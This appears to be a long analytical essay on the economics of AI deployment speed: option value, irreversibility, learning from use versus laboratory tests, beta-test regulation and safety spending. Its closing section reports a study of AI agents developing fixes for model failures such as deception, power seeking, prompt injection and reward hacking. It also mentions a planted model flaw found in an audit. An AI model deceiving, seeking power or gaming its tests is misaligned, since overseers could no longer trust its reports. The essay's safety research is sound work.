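These complications don't affect the base case, where deployment is all-or-nothing and only averages count. They matter when a government is choosing how widely to let a technology spread and the harm grows with use. They also affect what "scientific uncertainty" can justify. Gollier and colleagues write that more scientific uncertainty may call for stronger prevention today, and by this they mean that people expect research to change their beliefs a great deal. Their argument doesn't justify stronger prevention when people know very little and expect to learn nothing.

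### Prevention also sinks costs

With climate change, both emitting and cutting emissions can be hard to undo. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for about 120 years, which is a reason to hold back, but reducing emissions also involves steps that are hard to reverse. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, described most investment spending as largely irreversible and possible to delay, and that is as true of equipment for cutting pollution as of a coal-fired power station. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, recognised risks in both cutting emissions quickly and delaying. Countries that cut quickly may scrap power stations early and later find that they needn't have, but countries that delay may have to cut faster later and scrap even more.

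Gollier and colleagues describe two papers in which these opposing effects change the advice. Kolstad (1996) pointed out that a country can't immediately remove its pollution controls if it learns that the damage is low. In his model, where countries cannot relax their controls later, extra precaution is no longer the best policy. Ulph and Ulph (1997) found that even in a textbook model of global warming, the prospect of learning could justify higher emissions today.

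Irreversibility also matters for these calculations only if people might later want to reverse the step. In 2000, Gollier and colleagues took reversing emissions to mean removing more carbon dioxide than is emitted, and they thought people were unlikely to want that. They were more concerned that high emissions now would force sharp cuts later.

Delay can cause permanent losses in the base case too. While the company waits for the study, its engineers may leave for other jobs or a rival may take its customers for good. Waiting beats an irreversible deployment by 3.5, so the company should deploy now if the delay would cause a permanent loss greater than that.

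### The law or the deployment

Opponents of early AI regulation also use option value. In *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) compares a regulator to a firm that has the right but no obligation to invest. The regulator can act now or keep its authority in reserve until it knows more about what needs regulating. Legislators who write a new law for every innovation risk getting the rules wrong. Rinehart adds that waiting does not leave AI ungoverned, because the American federal government already has more than 500 regulations, standards and other governance documents that bear on AI, as well as powers to protect consumers and recall products.

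If a bad law is hard to repeal, that is a good reason to wait before passing one. But companies keep deploying while legislators wait, and some of those deployments may be irreversible too. Waiting leaves the legislature free to choose a rule, but the rule may then come too late. Rinehart answers people who fear for human survival by saying that detection matters more than prevention. In the base case, though, a study that detects the danger after an irreversible deployment saves nothing.

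*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) uses option value to argue for restraining the technology itself. In its model, a firm can scale a technology up but never down, so restraint today preserves the option of halting later if the news is bad. The paper recommends that the regulator cap how far the firm can scale up in each period and adjust the cap as it learns more.

The firm in this model knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, because it doesn't bear all of the harm or gets an outsized share of the gains. The cap stops it from going too fast. If the firm chooses to go slower than the cap allows, society also benefits, because a pace that seems too risky to the firm would be even worse for everyone else. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst-case result across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences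 of this kind it might have. They leave open where to set the cap and how to enforce it.

They do not think every proposed restraint was wise. In their view, the 2023 pause letter now looks premature, because by June 2026, when they wrote, more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling up had taught people a great deal. Those lessons count against the letter, but the lack of serious harm is weaker evidence, because a risky decision can easily turn out well. In the base case, the technology proves safe 85% of the time, but waiting is still the better choice if deployment is irreversible.

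Rinehart reaches a different conclusion from Koh and Sanguanmoo largely because they are concerned about different irreversible steps. The base case can include both. Suppose a government delays the technology by law and the study is certain to finish between the periods. Let r be the chance that the government lifts the delay if the study finds the technology safe, and s the chance that a company already using the technology withdraws it if the study finds it harmful. Then waiting is worth 8.5r and deploying now is worth 5 + 6s.

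If the government is sure to lift the delay and nobody can withdraw the technology, waiting is worth 8.5 and blind deployment is worth 5. If there is only a 50% chance that the government will lift the delay, waiting is worth 4.25, and the delay is a mistake even though the deployment is irreversible. Whenever blind deployment has a positive expected value, waiting can be better only if r is greater than s, which means that the law must be easier to undo than the deployment.

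Legislators can make a delay easier to undo by having it expire unless they vote to renew it. But companies then don't know which rules will apply in a few years. Pindyck found that irreversible investment is especially sensitive to risk, so some companies may put off spending, including on safeguards, until the rules are settled.

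## Do the dangers show with time or only with use?

In the two-period base case, the study finishes at the same time whether or not anyone has deployed the technology. That is realistic for a laboratory study, but not when the dangers can be discovered only through use.

Economists have modelled both possibilities for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assumed that people learn about the dangers of AI as time passes, and concluded that society should adopt it gradually, possibly over decades. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumed that people learn about the dangers only by using AI, and concluded that this is often a reason to adopt it sooner. In both models the planner cares only about average results and it may be impossible to undo a deployment, so the advice differs mainly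 because the assumptions about learning differ.

### When time alone reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman describe an economy with many sectors that all start with an old technology. Each sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology will turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster is going to happen, it has the same chance of arriving each year until it does.

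When a disaster strikes, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become. Those sectors would then want to return to the old technology, but some can't. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which may not be able to get rid of language models such as ChatGPT even after it is clear that they harm students' learning.

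Each year without a disaster lowers the planner's estimate of the chance that one will ever happen. In the paper's numerical example, that estimate starts at 20%, and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years on average to arrive. If one is coming, it has a 63% chance of happening within the first 20 years, so if those years pass without a disaster, the estimate falls to about 8%.

A sector should switch when one year's gain from the new technology exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it. If the technology suits all sectors equally well, the condition is:

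Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [ Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (h − 1) Q_N / (ρ − g_N) ]

Q_N and Q_O are the outputs of the new and old technologies, so the left side is the gain. On the right, μ is the current belief that there will be a disaster, λ is the chance that it arrives in a given year if there is one (5%), and η is the chance that a sector cannot switch back (one half). The product of these three starts at 0.5% a year.

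The terms in square brackets are a stuck sector's losses. The sector permanently loses the old technology's output and suffers damage equal to h times the new technology's output. In the example, h ranges from 1 in the safest sector to 5 in the most dangerous. The growth rates of the new and old technologies are g_N and g_O, and ρ is the planner's discount rate (4%). Dividing by the difference between ρ and a growth rate gives the total discounted loss over all future years.

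Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology improves by 2% a year and that the new one starts out equally good. They try two growth rates for the new one, 2.6% and 3.8%. If no disaster has happened yet, their formula gives the following shares of sectors that should be using the new technology.

| Year | Belief that there will be a disaster | Sectors using it, 2.6% growth | Sectors using it, 3.8% growth |
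|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 13% | 0 | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Full adoption takes about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one. The safest sectors adopt first. Adoption then speeds up because each time the believed probability of a disaster halves, the damage that a sector can risk roughly doubles.

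Society should take longer to adopt a technology that improves faster. Faster growth does make the technology attractive earlier, so adoption starts in about year 9 instead of year 18, but it also makes the damage grow faster in the sectors that cannot switch back. At 2.6% growth, the planner counts a permanent loss as about 71 times its current yearly size (1 divided by 1.4%). At 3.8% growth, the planner counts the same loss as 500 times. From about year 22, the extra damage outweighs the extra output, and the faster technology should be in fewer sectors than the slower one. A short delay also loses only a small part of the benefits when growth is fast, because most of them lie far in the future.

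This result depends on the damage being large. If the damage in a sector is smaller than what the new technology produces there (h below 1), using the technology in that sector will eventually be worthwhile even after a disaster, and faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner. Gradual adoption is still best, because a sector that gets stuck with the technology too early may lose output until the technology has improved enough. Acemoglu and Lensman add that when nobody knows how large the damage would be, any chance of large damage lengthens the best delay, even if the average damage is small.

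The dates are rough. Acemoglu and Lensman describe a "huge amount of uncertainty" about the values used to calculate them. If a disaster took 10 years on average to appear instead of 20, full adoption at the lower growth rate would take about 32 years instead of 43. If the new technology started out 20% better than the old one, full adoption would take about 35 years. The gap between the results for the two growth rates is even less reliable, because 3.8% is very close to the discount rate of 4%. It also depends on stuck sectors staying stuck for ever, while the damage keeps growing and nobody finds a way to reduce it.

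Companies would go faster than this if left alone, because they bear only part of the damage. In one illustration, companies bear all of the damage in the safest sector but less than half in the most dangerous, and they would finish adopting the slower-growing technology after about 30 years. A separate tax for each sector could correct this. If a government can't set taxes that way, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a certain date and letting the others choose whether to use it.

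The planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model can wait because time alone brings information about the danger, even if no one uses the technology. At the lower growth rate, no sector uses the new technology for the first 18 years, yet the probability the planner assigns to a disaster still falls from 20% to 9%. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widespread. That is plausible for a danger that researchers can study in a laboratory. But if a danger would appear only once companies had adopted the technology, the planner would learn nothing about it from 18 years without adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman leave that case to future research, and Gans takes it up.

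### When only use reveals the danger

Gans's model has two periods, and in each the planner chooses what share of possible users gets the technology. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of possible users who have it then, so the planner has a 30% chance at 30% adoption and no chance if nobody uses it.

He compares this with learning in a laboratory, where the chance of discovery doesn't depend on how many people use the technology. The table shows how each kind of learning affects adoption in the first period, compared with no prospect of learning. Optimists are people who would deploy the technology if they could never learn more, and pessimists are those who would not. In the base case, the dividing line is a 20% chance of harm.

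| | Deployment is reversible | Deployment is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from use | faster | slower for optimists, possibly faster for pessimists |
| Learning in the laboratory | no change | slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Learning in a laboratory is never a reason to deploy sooner in this model, because early deployment does not bring the findings any closer.

When people learn about a reversible technology by using it, they have a reason to deploy it even if it looks like a bad bet. Suppose the chance of harm in the base case is 30% instead of 15%. One period of full deployment is then worth −5 on average, but it reveals for certain whether the technology is safe. If it is, people gain 10 in the second period, and a 70% chance of that gain is worth 7. Deploying is therefore worth 2 overall, while withholding is worth 0. Deploying is better than withholding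 whenever the chance of harm is below one in three.

*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, an Economic Policy summary for general readers, describes the precautionary argument as "turned on its head" when people can learn about harms only in the real world. In the published version of his paper, Gans (2025) likewise concludes that learning from use generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible.

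Irreversible deployment is harder, because early users help to reveal the danger but cannot escape it. Return to a 15% chance of harm. At a scale of x (between 0 and 1), the first period is worth 2.5x. In the second period, the planner extends the technology to everyone unless the first period has revealed a danger. If it has, the early users are stuck, but the rest are spared. This happens with a probability of 15% times x, and it saves a loss of 40 for a share 1 − x of users. Learning is therefore worth 6x(1 − x), and the total is:

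2.5 + 2.5x + 6x(1 − x)

| Share of users in the first period | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 25% | 0.6 | 3.6 | 4.25 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 4 | 5.25 |
| 71% | 1.8 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| 100% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

Learning is worth nothing if nobody uses the technology, because nobody finds the danger, or if everybody uses it, because nobody is left to protect. If learning were the only benefit, the best scale would be one half. The expected gain from early use raises the best scale to about 71%, which is worth 5.5, compared with 5 for full rollout and 2.5 for none.

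The best scale depends heavily on the chance of harm. If that chance is below about 11%, it is best to deploy to everyone at once, even irreversibly. At 20%, the best scale is one half. Pessimists should deploy only up to a chance of about 23%, at a scale of a little over 40%. So the prospect of learning from use rarely justifies an irreversible step for a pessimist.

Two formulas in the January 2024 manuscript do not match the objectives from which Gans derives them. Let b be the benefit (10), d the damage (50, which leaves a harmful technology worth −40), μ the chance of harm, and δ the weight on the second period (1 in the base case). The best irreversible scale, when it lies between 0 and 1, is then:

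x = 1/2 + (b − μd) / (2δμ(d − b))

The manuscript instead has b − μd + b(1 − δμ) over the same denominator. That would put the best scale in the base case at 92%, which is worth only 5.25. When deployment is reversible, deploying to learn is worthwhile up to a chance of harm of (1 + δ)b / (d + δb), or one in three. The manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, which would raise the limit to one in two. Following that formula at a 40% chance of harm would lose 4 on average. These mistakes do not affect the directions in Gans's table.

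### What a laboratory can find

Gans thinks laboratories work well when the process researchers study is the same one that operates in the real world. This is often true of drugs, buildings and physical products, and governments already require tests of these before use. It is less often true when AI interacts with human behaviour, because people respond to the AI in different ways and then to one another's responses.

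One of his examples is generative AI in education, which makes it harder to assess students and could sap their motivation, but over a longer period may give them new, personal ways to learn. A short laboratory study might find only the harms and delay a useful product. The opposite can happen with a new social network algorithm, which may look harmless in a short test but change behaviour much more broadly once everyone uses it.

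Learning, whether over time or through use, may not help with some consequences. Gans sets aside the fear that AI will concentrate political and economic power, because it isn't clear that any learning process could guide policy on it. He thinks this problem probably needs broader changes to institutions.

Most technologies have dangers of several kinds, and a company can run laboratory tests while it deploys. Suppose that in the irreversible base case, laboratory tests have some chance of exposing a real danger during the first period, and use has a separate chance of exposing it, equal to the scale of deployment. The best scale of deployment then falls as the tests become more likely to expose the danger.

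| Chance that the laboratory exposes a real danger | Best scale in the first period | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 5.5 |
| 25% | 61% | 5.7 |
| 50% | 42% | 6 |
| 75% | 0 | 7 |
| 100% | 0 | 8.5 |

Once laboratory tests can expose about 71% of real dangers, early deployment adds too little information to justify the risk, and people should wait. The case for a pause therefore gets stronger as laboratory tests improve. Someone who wants a pause because present tests are poor would also have to expect the tests to improve a good deal during the pause, or think the harm so severe that the technology should stay off the market in any case.

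Safeguards favor faster deployment. If they cut the loss a harmful technology causes from 40 to 20, immediate full rollout becomes the best choice in the irreversible base case, even with no laboratory. Gans also finds that reducing harm can partly replace learning about it. He mentions social security and education for people who lose their jobs, tools against misinformation, and spending on cybersecurity.

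### A cap on the rate of scaling

The adjustable cap that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend comes from a model in which a firm learns both as it scales the technology up and as time passes. These two sources of learning may be linked, because a later discovery can change how people interpret an earlier sign.

The regulator first works out what scale it would choose for each period if it ran the firm itself, using everything it had learned by then. It then caps the firm at that scale.

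In the base case without a laboratory, the regulator would set the cap at 71% in the first period. It would raise the cap to 100% in the second period if no danger appeared and keep it at 71% if one did. With a laboratory that exposes half of real dangers, the first-period cap would be 42%.

No policy can guarantee society more than the regulator's own plan is worth, because the firm might know only what the regulator knows, and no policy can then do better than that plan. The cap guarantees at least this much against every other firm the regulator might face. A firm that goes right up to the cap is following the plan, and if it stops short, society does at least as well, because the firm is more willing than the regulator to take risks.

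A regulator must also have reason to keep its rule once the firm has responded to it. Some other rules give the same guarantee, such as one that charges the firm at a small scale and drops the charge as the firm approaches the cap. But the falling charge encourages the firm to keep scaling up. Once the rule was in force, the regulator could benefit society by smoothing out the charge, so that some firms stopped earlier. A firm that foresaw this would not expect the rule to last. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that when the technology has a limited number of possible scales, the plain adjustable cap is the only one of the rules with the best guarantee that the regulator would never want to replace.

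The guarantee protects society against surprises about the firm but not against the regulator's mistakes. In the base case without a laboratory, a regulator who put the chance of harm at 10% would set no limit, while one who applied the same rule but put the chance at 30% would ban the technology in the first period. Agreeing on an adjustable cap therefore wouldn't end the disagreement over how dangerous the technology is, though the regulators could agree in advance on what evidence would make them change the cap.

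### Learning from a few users

In Gans's model, releasing a technology to 5% of users has only a 5% chance of revealing a danger, which is why the best irreversible scale is so large. This proportionality simplifies the algebra but describes many products poorly. If a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice to one user in a hundred, a company can find that out without millions of users.

Suppose that in the base case, a release to 5% of users would be certain to reveal any danger. Even if those users could never go back, it would be worth 8.3, almost as much as the 8.5 from waiting for a perfect study. Someone who put the chance of harm at 50% should also choose the limited release, because it would be worth about 3.3 to them and withholding the technology would be worth nothing.

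Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model this kind of release, known as a beta test. In their model, a developer can sell an AI system to everyone at once or to a small group first, and can withdraw it later. The first few users provide the most information, and beyond a certain number, more users add none. If the expected harm is small, the best policy is to release the system to everyone. If the expected harm is too large for that, it is still best to test the system on some people, provided the results might justify a full release and the test costs nothing to set up.

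The best size for the test depends on the ratio of the expected future gain from the information to the net harm from giving the system to one more person now. If the chance of learning something grows with the square root of the number of testers, doubling this ratio makes the best test four times as large, up to the point where more testers would add nothing. A developer who ignores the harm to outsiders will choose a bigger test than is best for society, or skip the test altogether.

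Developers and society also react differently to the results. They agree about systems that turn out to be very safe or very harmful, but developers will release some systems in between that do more harm than good. Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2023) recommended mandatory beta tests and making developers liable for harm to others in an earlier version of the paper. By 2026 they had concluded that liability is not enough when developers are more optimistic than everybody else, because developers who expect no harm don't expect to pay damages.

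If a tax is based on the regulator's forecast of harm, the right amount depends on what the developer believes, so a developer could lower its bill by pretending to be more worried than it is. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend approval in two stages, which doesn't require the regulator to know what the developer believes. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release the system immediately or has to test it on a limited group. It then uses the results to decide whether to allow a full release or make the developer withdraw the system.

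This policy resembles the regulatory sandboxes that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced in 2015, in which firms test new products on a limited number of customers. More than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach. Guerreiro and colleagues see the restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a voluntary test of this kind.

Their argument works only if early results are a fair guide to later ones. In the model, the harm in the first period equals the long-run harm plus a random error that averages zero, so a test can overstate or understate the harm but isn't biased. This assumption fits a fault that appears the same way every time someone uses the product. It doesn't fit a harm that builds up, such as students gradually losing the ability to write without help, because an early test will nearly always underestimate it. It also doesn't fit a harm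 that appears only when most people use the technology. A test on 5% of voters would probably reveal little about what happens to an election when every campaign and voter uses AI.

### Shipping and learning

OpenAI uses the term *iterative deployment* for putting out a series of increasingly capable systems and learning from each before releasing the next. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the idea in a 2025 interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote. He expected serious or potentially serious problems with cybersecurity and biology in the short term, and thought the long-term risks were hard to imagine or model in detail. He accepted that the risks were real, but believed that developers could deal with them properly only by releasing products and learning from the results.

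There is a good argument for releasing a technology to discover its dangers when nobody can list them in advance, because millions of users will try things that no researcher would. If a company can also withdraw or repair the product quickly, Gans's analysis supports releasing it early.

But Altman's "only" is too strong. Laboratory work finds some dangers, as when Anthropic's teams identified a flaw that their colleagues had planted in a model. And a company can often learn from users without releasing a product to all of them. In a June 2024 newspaper commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans himself opposed a pause but recommended more small-scale experiments to find harms while people could still limit the damage.

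A more serious difficulty is that some harms may appear too late for anyone to act on them. Gans accepts that by the time a harm surfaces, developers may have taken one kind of AI so far that switching to a safer kind is difficult or impossible. He compares this with nuclear power, where military needs influenced the choice of reactor more than safety or efficiency did. He recommends public funding for approaches to AI that the market is neglecting, to keep alternatives available.

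Harms that appear late weaken the case for deploying a technology in order to learn about it. At a 30% chance of harm, reversible deployment was worth 2 because a full period of use was certain to reveal any danger. If a period of use had only a 50% chance of revealing it, deploying would be worth −4, and withholding the technology would be better. Someone who estimates a 30% chance of harm should deploy only if a period of use has at least a five in six chance of revealing the danger.

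Late harms have the opposite effect on an optimist with an irreversible technology. At a 15% chance of harm, the best plan was to start with 71% of users and spare the rest if something went wrong. But if even full use had less than a 42% chance of revealing the danger in time, holding some users back would rarely save them, and the optimist would do better to deploy to everyone immediately. Neither person can count on learning much, so each does what they would have done with no chance to learn. They then disagree about how likely and how severe the harm is, and experience will not settle that before they have to choose.

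Slow harms are also a reason to consider the number of users separately from how long they use a product. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for side effects that appear only after enough time has passed. If a side effect takes five years to appear, a company that goes from 1% of users to all of them within a year exposes a hundred times as many people, but learns no more about the side effect in that year than if it had stayed at 1%. A small group that keeps using the technology for years would reveal the harm while most people could still avoid it. Rapid iteration makes this harder, because if a developer replaces each model within a year, nobody uses any of them long enough to show the effects of five years of use.

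## Can more research money replace more time?

People who want to fund research while a technology spreads are counting on getting answers before serious harm occurs. More money can produce some answers sooner, but how much sooner depends on the kind of research needed.

*Parallel* research consists of tasks that different people can do at the same time, such as testing a chatbot in fifty languages. Ten times as many testers can finish in about a tenth of the time. In *sequential* research, each step depends on the result of the one before. However many engineers a company hires, they can't test a repair until someone has found the fault. *Time-bound* research has to wait for events. To learn how five years of using a product affects people, researchers have to wait until some people have used it for five years.

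Suppose a research programme has 12 months of work that can be divided among more staff, then 6 months of sequential work and 6 months of observation. With its present staff, it takes 24 months. Doubling the staff reduces this to 18 months, and ten times the staff reduces it to about 13. No budget can reduce it below 12 months, because the sequential work and the observation take that long with any number of staff.

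In the base case, if deployment is reversible, finishing a perfect study halfway through the first period instead of at the end raises the value of deploying now from 11 to 14, because people would withdraw a harmful technology sooner. If deployment is irreversible, the faster study is worth nothing to people who have already deployed, but it is worth 4.25 to people who are waiting, because they could start using a safe technology sooner. Supporters of delay therefore have at least as much reason as anyone else to pay for faster research.

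### A vaccine and a hormone

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and in December regulators in Britain and the United States authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech. The mumps vaccine of the 1960s, often cited as the fastest before that, took about four years to develop.

Vaccine makers normally wait for the results of one stage before paying for the next, because most candidates fail. In 2020, governments took over much of that financial risk. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, committed more than $10 billion, partly so that companies could manufacture doses while trials continued. Overlapping the stages saved a lot of time, but if a vaccine had failed, its manufacturer would have had to discard the doses.

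Money also shortened some of the waiting. Pfizer's main trial enrolled about 44,000 people, and its final analysis used 170 cases of Covid-19 among them. At the same infection rate, a trial half as large would have needed about twice as long to collect as many cases.

Money did not speed up other steps. Volunteers received their second dose three or four weeks after the first, and the American regulator wanted at least half of them followed for two months after that. Nobody could know in December 2020 how well the vaccines would protect people a year later. The programmes built on decades of earlier work on messenger RNA and several years of work on related coronaviruses, which no government could have bought in 2020. The trials were also too small to reveal a rare heart inflammation, mostly in young men, which doctors recognised in 2021 after millions of people had been vaccinated.

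Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic form of the hormone oestrogen. From the 1940s, doctors prescribed it to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. In 1971, doctors in Boston reported on eight young women with a very rare vaginal cancer. The mothers of seven had taken DES during pregnancy.

These cancers typically appeared when the daughters were in their teens or early twenties, and more money could not have shortened that wait. Even a large trial with decades of follow-up would probably have missed the danger. In 1953, researchers in Chicago published a trial of about 1,600 women, roughly half of whom took DES and would have had about 400 daughters. Later estimates put the risk of this cancer at around one in a thousand exposed daughters, so most likely none of the 400 would have developed it. Mice mature within weeks, and researchers later produced similar tumours in them. But in the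 1940s nobody had a particular reason to look for a cancer that would appear a generation later, and a result in mice would have been at most a warning.

The Chicago trial did find that DES failed to prevent miscarriages. A drug with no benefit isn't worth even a small unknown risk, so that finding was reason enough to stop, but many doctors kept prescribing it. Even when no amount of money can reveal a harm early, funding research may quickly answer another question that would settle the decision, such as whether a drug works.

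### How much should society spend?

Economists who calculate how much to spend on AI safety have to assume how much the spending will reduce the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, models a society that divides its income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. After ten years, the society faces a one-time risk of extinction, which is 1% if it has spent nothing on reducing it.

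Jones values each life at about $10 million, as American government agencies do when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP) per head. He leaves out the value of future generations, so his case for spending rests entirely on people alive now.

His assumption about what the spending achieves can be written as:

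Remaining risk = δ × [ (1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^X ]

Here δ is the risk with no spending (1%), φ is the largest share of that risk that spending could remove (one half), and X is total spending, measured in years of GDP. The effectiveness of spending, ξ, is the share of the removable risk that spending one year of GDP would eliminate, which Jones also sets at one half.

With these values, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or about $13,400 per American per year. The total is 1.58 years of GDP. This spending removes two-thirds of the removable risk, which lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%.

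Jones then ran 10 million simulations with other values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. It was zero in 33% of them, because the risk was very low or spending did too little to reduce it.

The results depend heavily on ξ. If spending a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk instead of half, the best level of spending falls from 15.8% to 7.2% of GDP. If it would remove only a tenth, society should spend nothing. Jones acknowledges great uncertainty about such values and tries a range from 0 to 0.99.

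The formula also makes money and time interchangeable, because only total spending counts. Spending 20% of GDP for five years removes exactly as much risk as spending 10% for ten years. That would be reasonable if all safety research could be done in parallel. To the extent that research must wait for earlier results or takes a fixed amount of time, the formula overstates what a crash programme could achieve. Even in Jones's model, though, extra time helps. If the danger is five years away, he recommends spending 16.9% of GDP a year, which leaves a risk of 0.78%. If it is twenty years away, he recommends 10.2% a year, which leaves 0.62%.

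Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate how much society should be willing to pay for safety if it can't halt AI development. They find that even at a very low estimate of the risk, society should give up at least 10% of its consumption every year, forever, and they conclude that it invests far too little in AI safety. But they assume that the payment guarantees no catastrophe will happen, which is an even stronger assumption than Jones's. Willingness to pay for safety is a good reason to look for research worth funding, but it doesn't show that there is enough such research to justify spending on that scale.

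### What developers spend now

Figures for actual spending are poor. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that, in one week of 2026, about 6% of its research computing power went to safety. The estimate relies on staff labelling the work as best they could.

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of its spending on computing for safety research. The company spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times the $1.39 billion it spent in the same quarter of 2025. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its computing costs in the first half of 2026. The rest covered research, model development, internal use and free users, but the accounts do not break it down further. If between half and three-quarters of the second quarter's spending went on research, and the one week was typical,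 Anthropic spent roughly $170 million to $250 million on computing for safety research in those three months, not counting salaries.

Developers and researchers have proposed much larger shares. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. In 2024, Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

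Amounts can change a lot while a share stays constant. If Anthropic's share had also been 6% a year earlier, its spending on computing for safety would have roughly quadrupled since then, as would its spending on other research and the difference between the two.

Estimates for the whole field are even less certain. A news column in DT Next, an Indian newspaper, put spending at 0.03% of what Jones said could be justified. That is about $90 million a year if the comparison is with 1% of American GDP, or about $1.4 billion if it is with his 15.8%. The totals also depend on what people count as safety research, since some of it also makes models more capable. Gan points out that developers don't yet keep the accounts an auditor would need to check how they divide their computing power.

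### Diminishing returns

Extra money helps less if researchers have already taken up the best ideas or are waiting for one another's results. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, represents this with a *learning multiplier*, as part of a larger model of how fast AI should advance:

y(s) = ψ + (1 − ψ) × (s / s₀)^α

Here s is the share of a developer's computing power that goes to safety research, and s₀ is its usual share, which Gan sets at 5%. The multiplier y is the speed of learning relative to its speed at s₀. A fraction ψ of learning, such as what a developer finds out by studying models already in use, needs no dedicated computing power. The exponent α determines how quickly returns diminish. Gan sets both ψ and α at one half.

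The last column of the table converts the multiplier into time.

| Share of computing power for safety | Speed of learning | Months to learn what takes a year at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 24 |
| 5% | 1 | 12 |
| 10% | 1.21 | 9.9 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 8 |
| 55% | 2.16 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 2.74 | 4.4 |

A developer that put all its computing power into safety research would use twenty times its usual share but learn only 2.74 times as fast. Raising the share from 5% to 10% would save about two months on a year's worth of learning, while raising it from 55% to 100% would save little more than one. A developer with less than four months to learn a year's worth could not do it even with all its computing power.

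The multiplier is an assumption. Gan calls these settings illustrative and says that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger. If returns did not diminish at all (α = 1), twenty times the share would speed up learning 10.5 times. A developer could then do a year's research in under six weeks, and funding could replace most of a delay. If nine-tenths of learning needed no dedicated computing power, the same increase would speed up learning only 1.35 times, and a year's research would still take almost nine months.

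The formula also uses the share of computing power devoted to safety, not the amount. Under it, a developer that doubled its chips and kept 5% of them on safety would learn no faster, which seems too pessimistic if its researchers are short of chips. Gan also tests versions in which the amount counts.

### Automated alignment research

AI may be able to speed up the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that make other models behave better. Chen and Kirchner work with Anthropic, and Wen is at the University of California, Berkeley.

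The agents worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- complying with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get round a model's safety training
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in the material a model is processing
- seeking power
- deception
- hallucination, here meaning claims that a given source doesn't support
- social bias
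- violating privacy
- reward hacking, or exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

For each of these failures, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up as a short paper. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and a separate program scored the result on three to five public benchmarks. The agents could see one another's results and build on one another's code. They were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train on benchmark questions, and any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified.

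According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw. Selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had published on at least one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On average, the agents took the lead after 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the humans earned $150.

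The comparison gives the agents an advantage. The humans never saw a score and couldn't improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which were bound to do well by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea improved the benchmark scores without damaging the model's other abilities, so the agents needed only a small success to win. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison, and they note that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better with more time and resources.

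In a further experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on an automated behavioural test, which is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. The version Anthropic released scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 chose the data by repeatedly checking scores on this test, which covered only the same ten failures, so the two versions may differ more in other respects.

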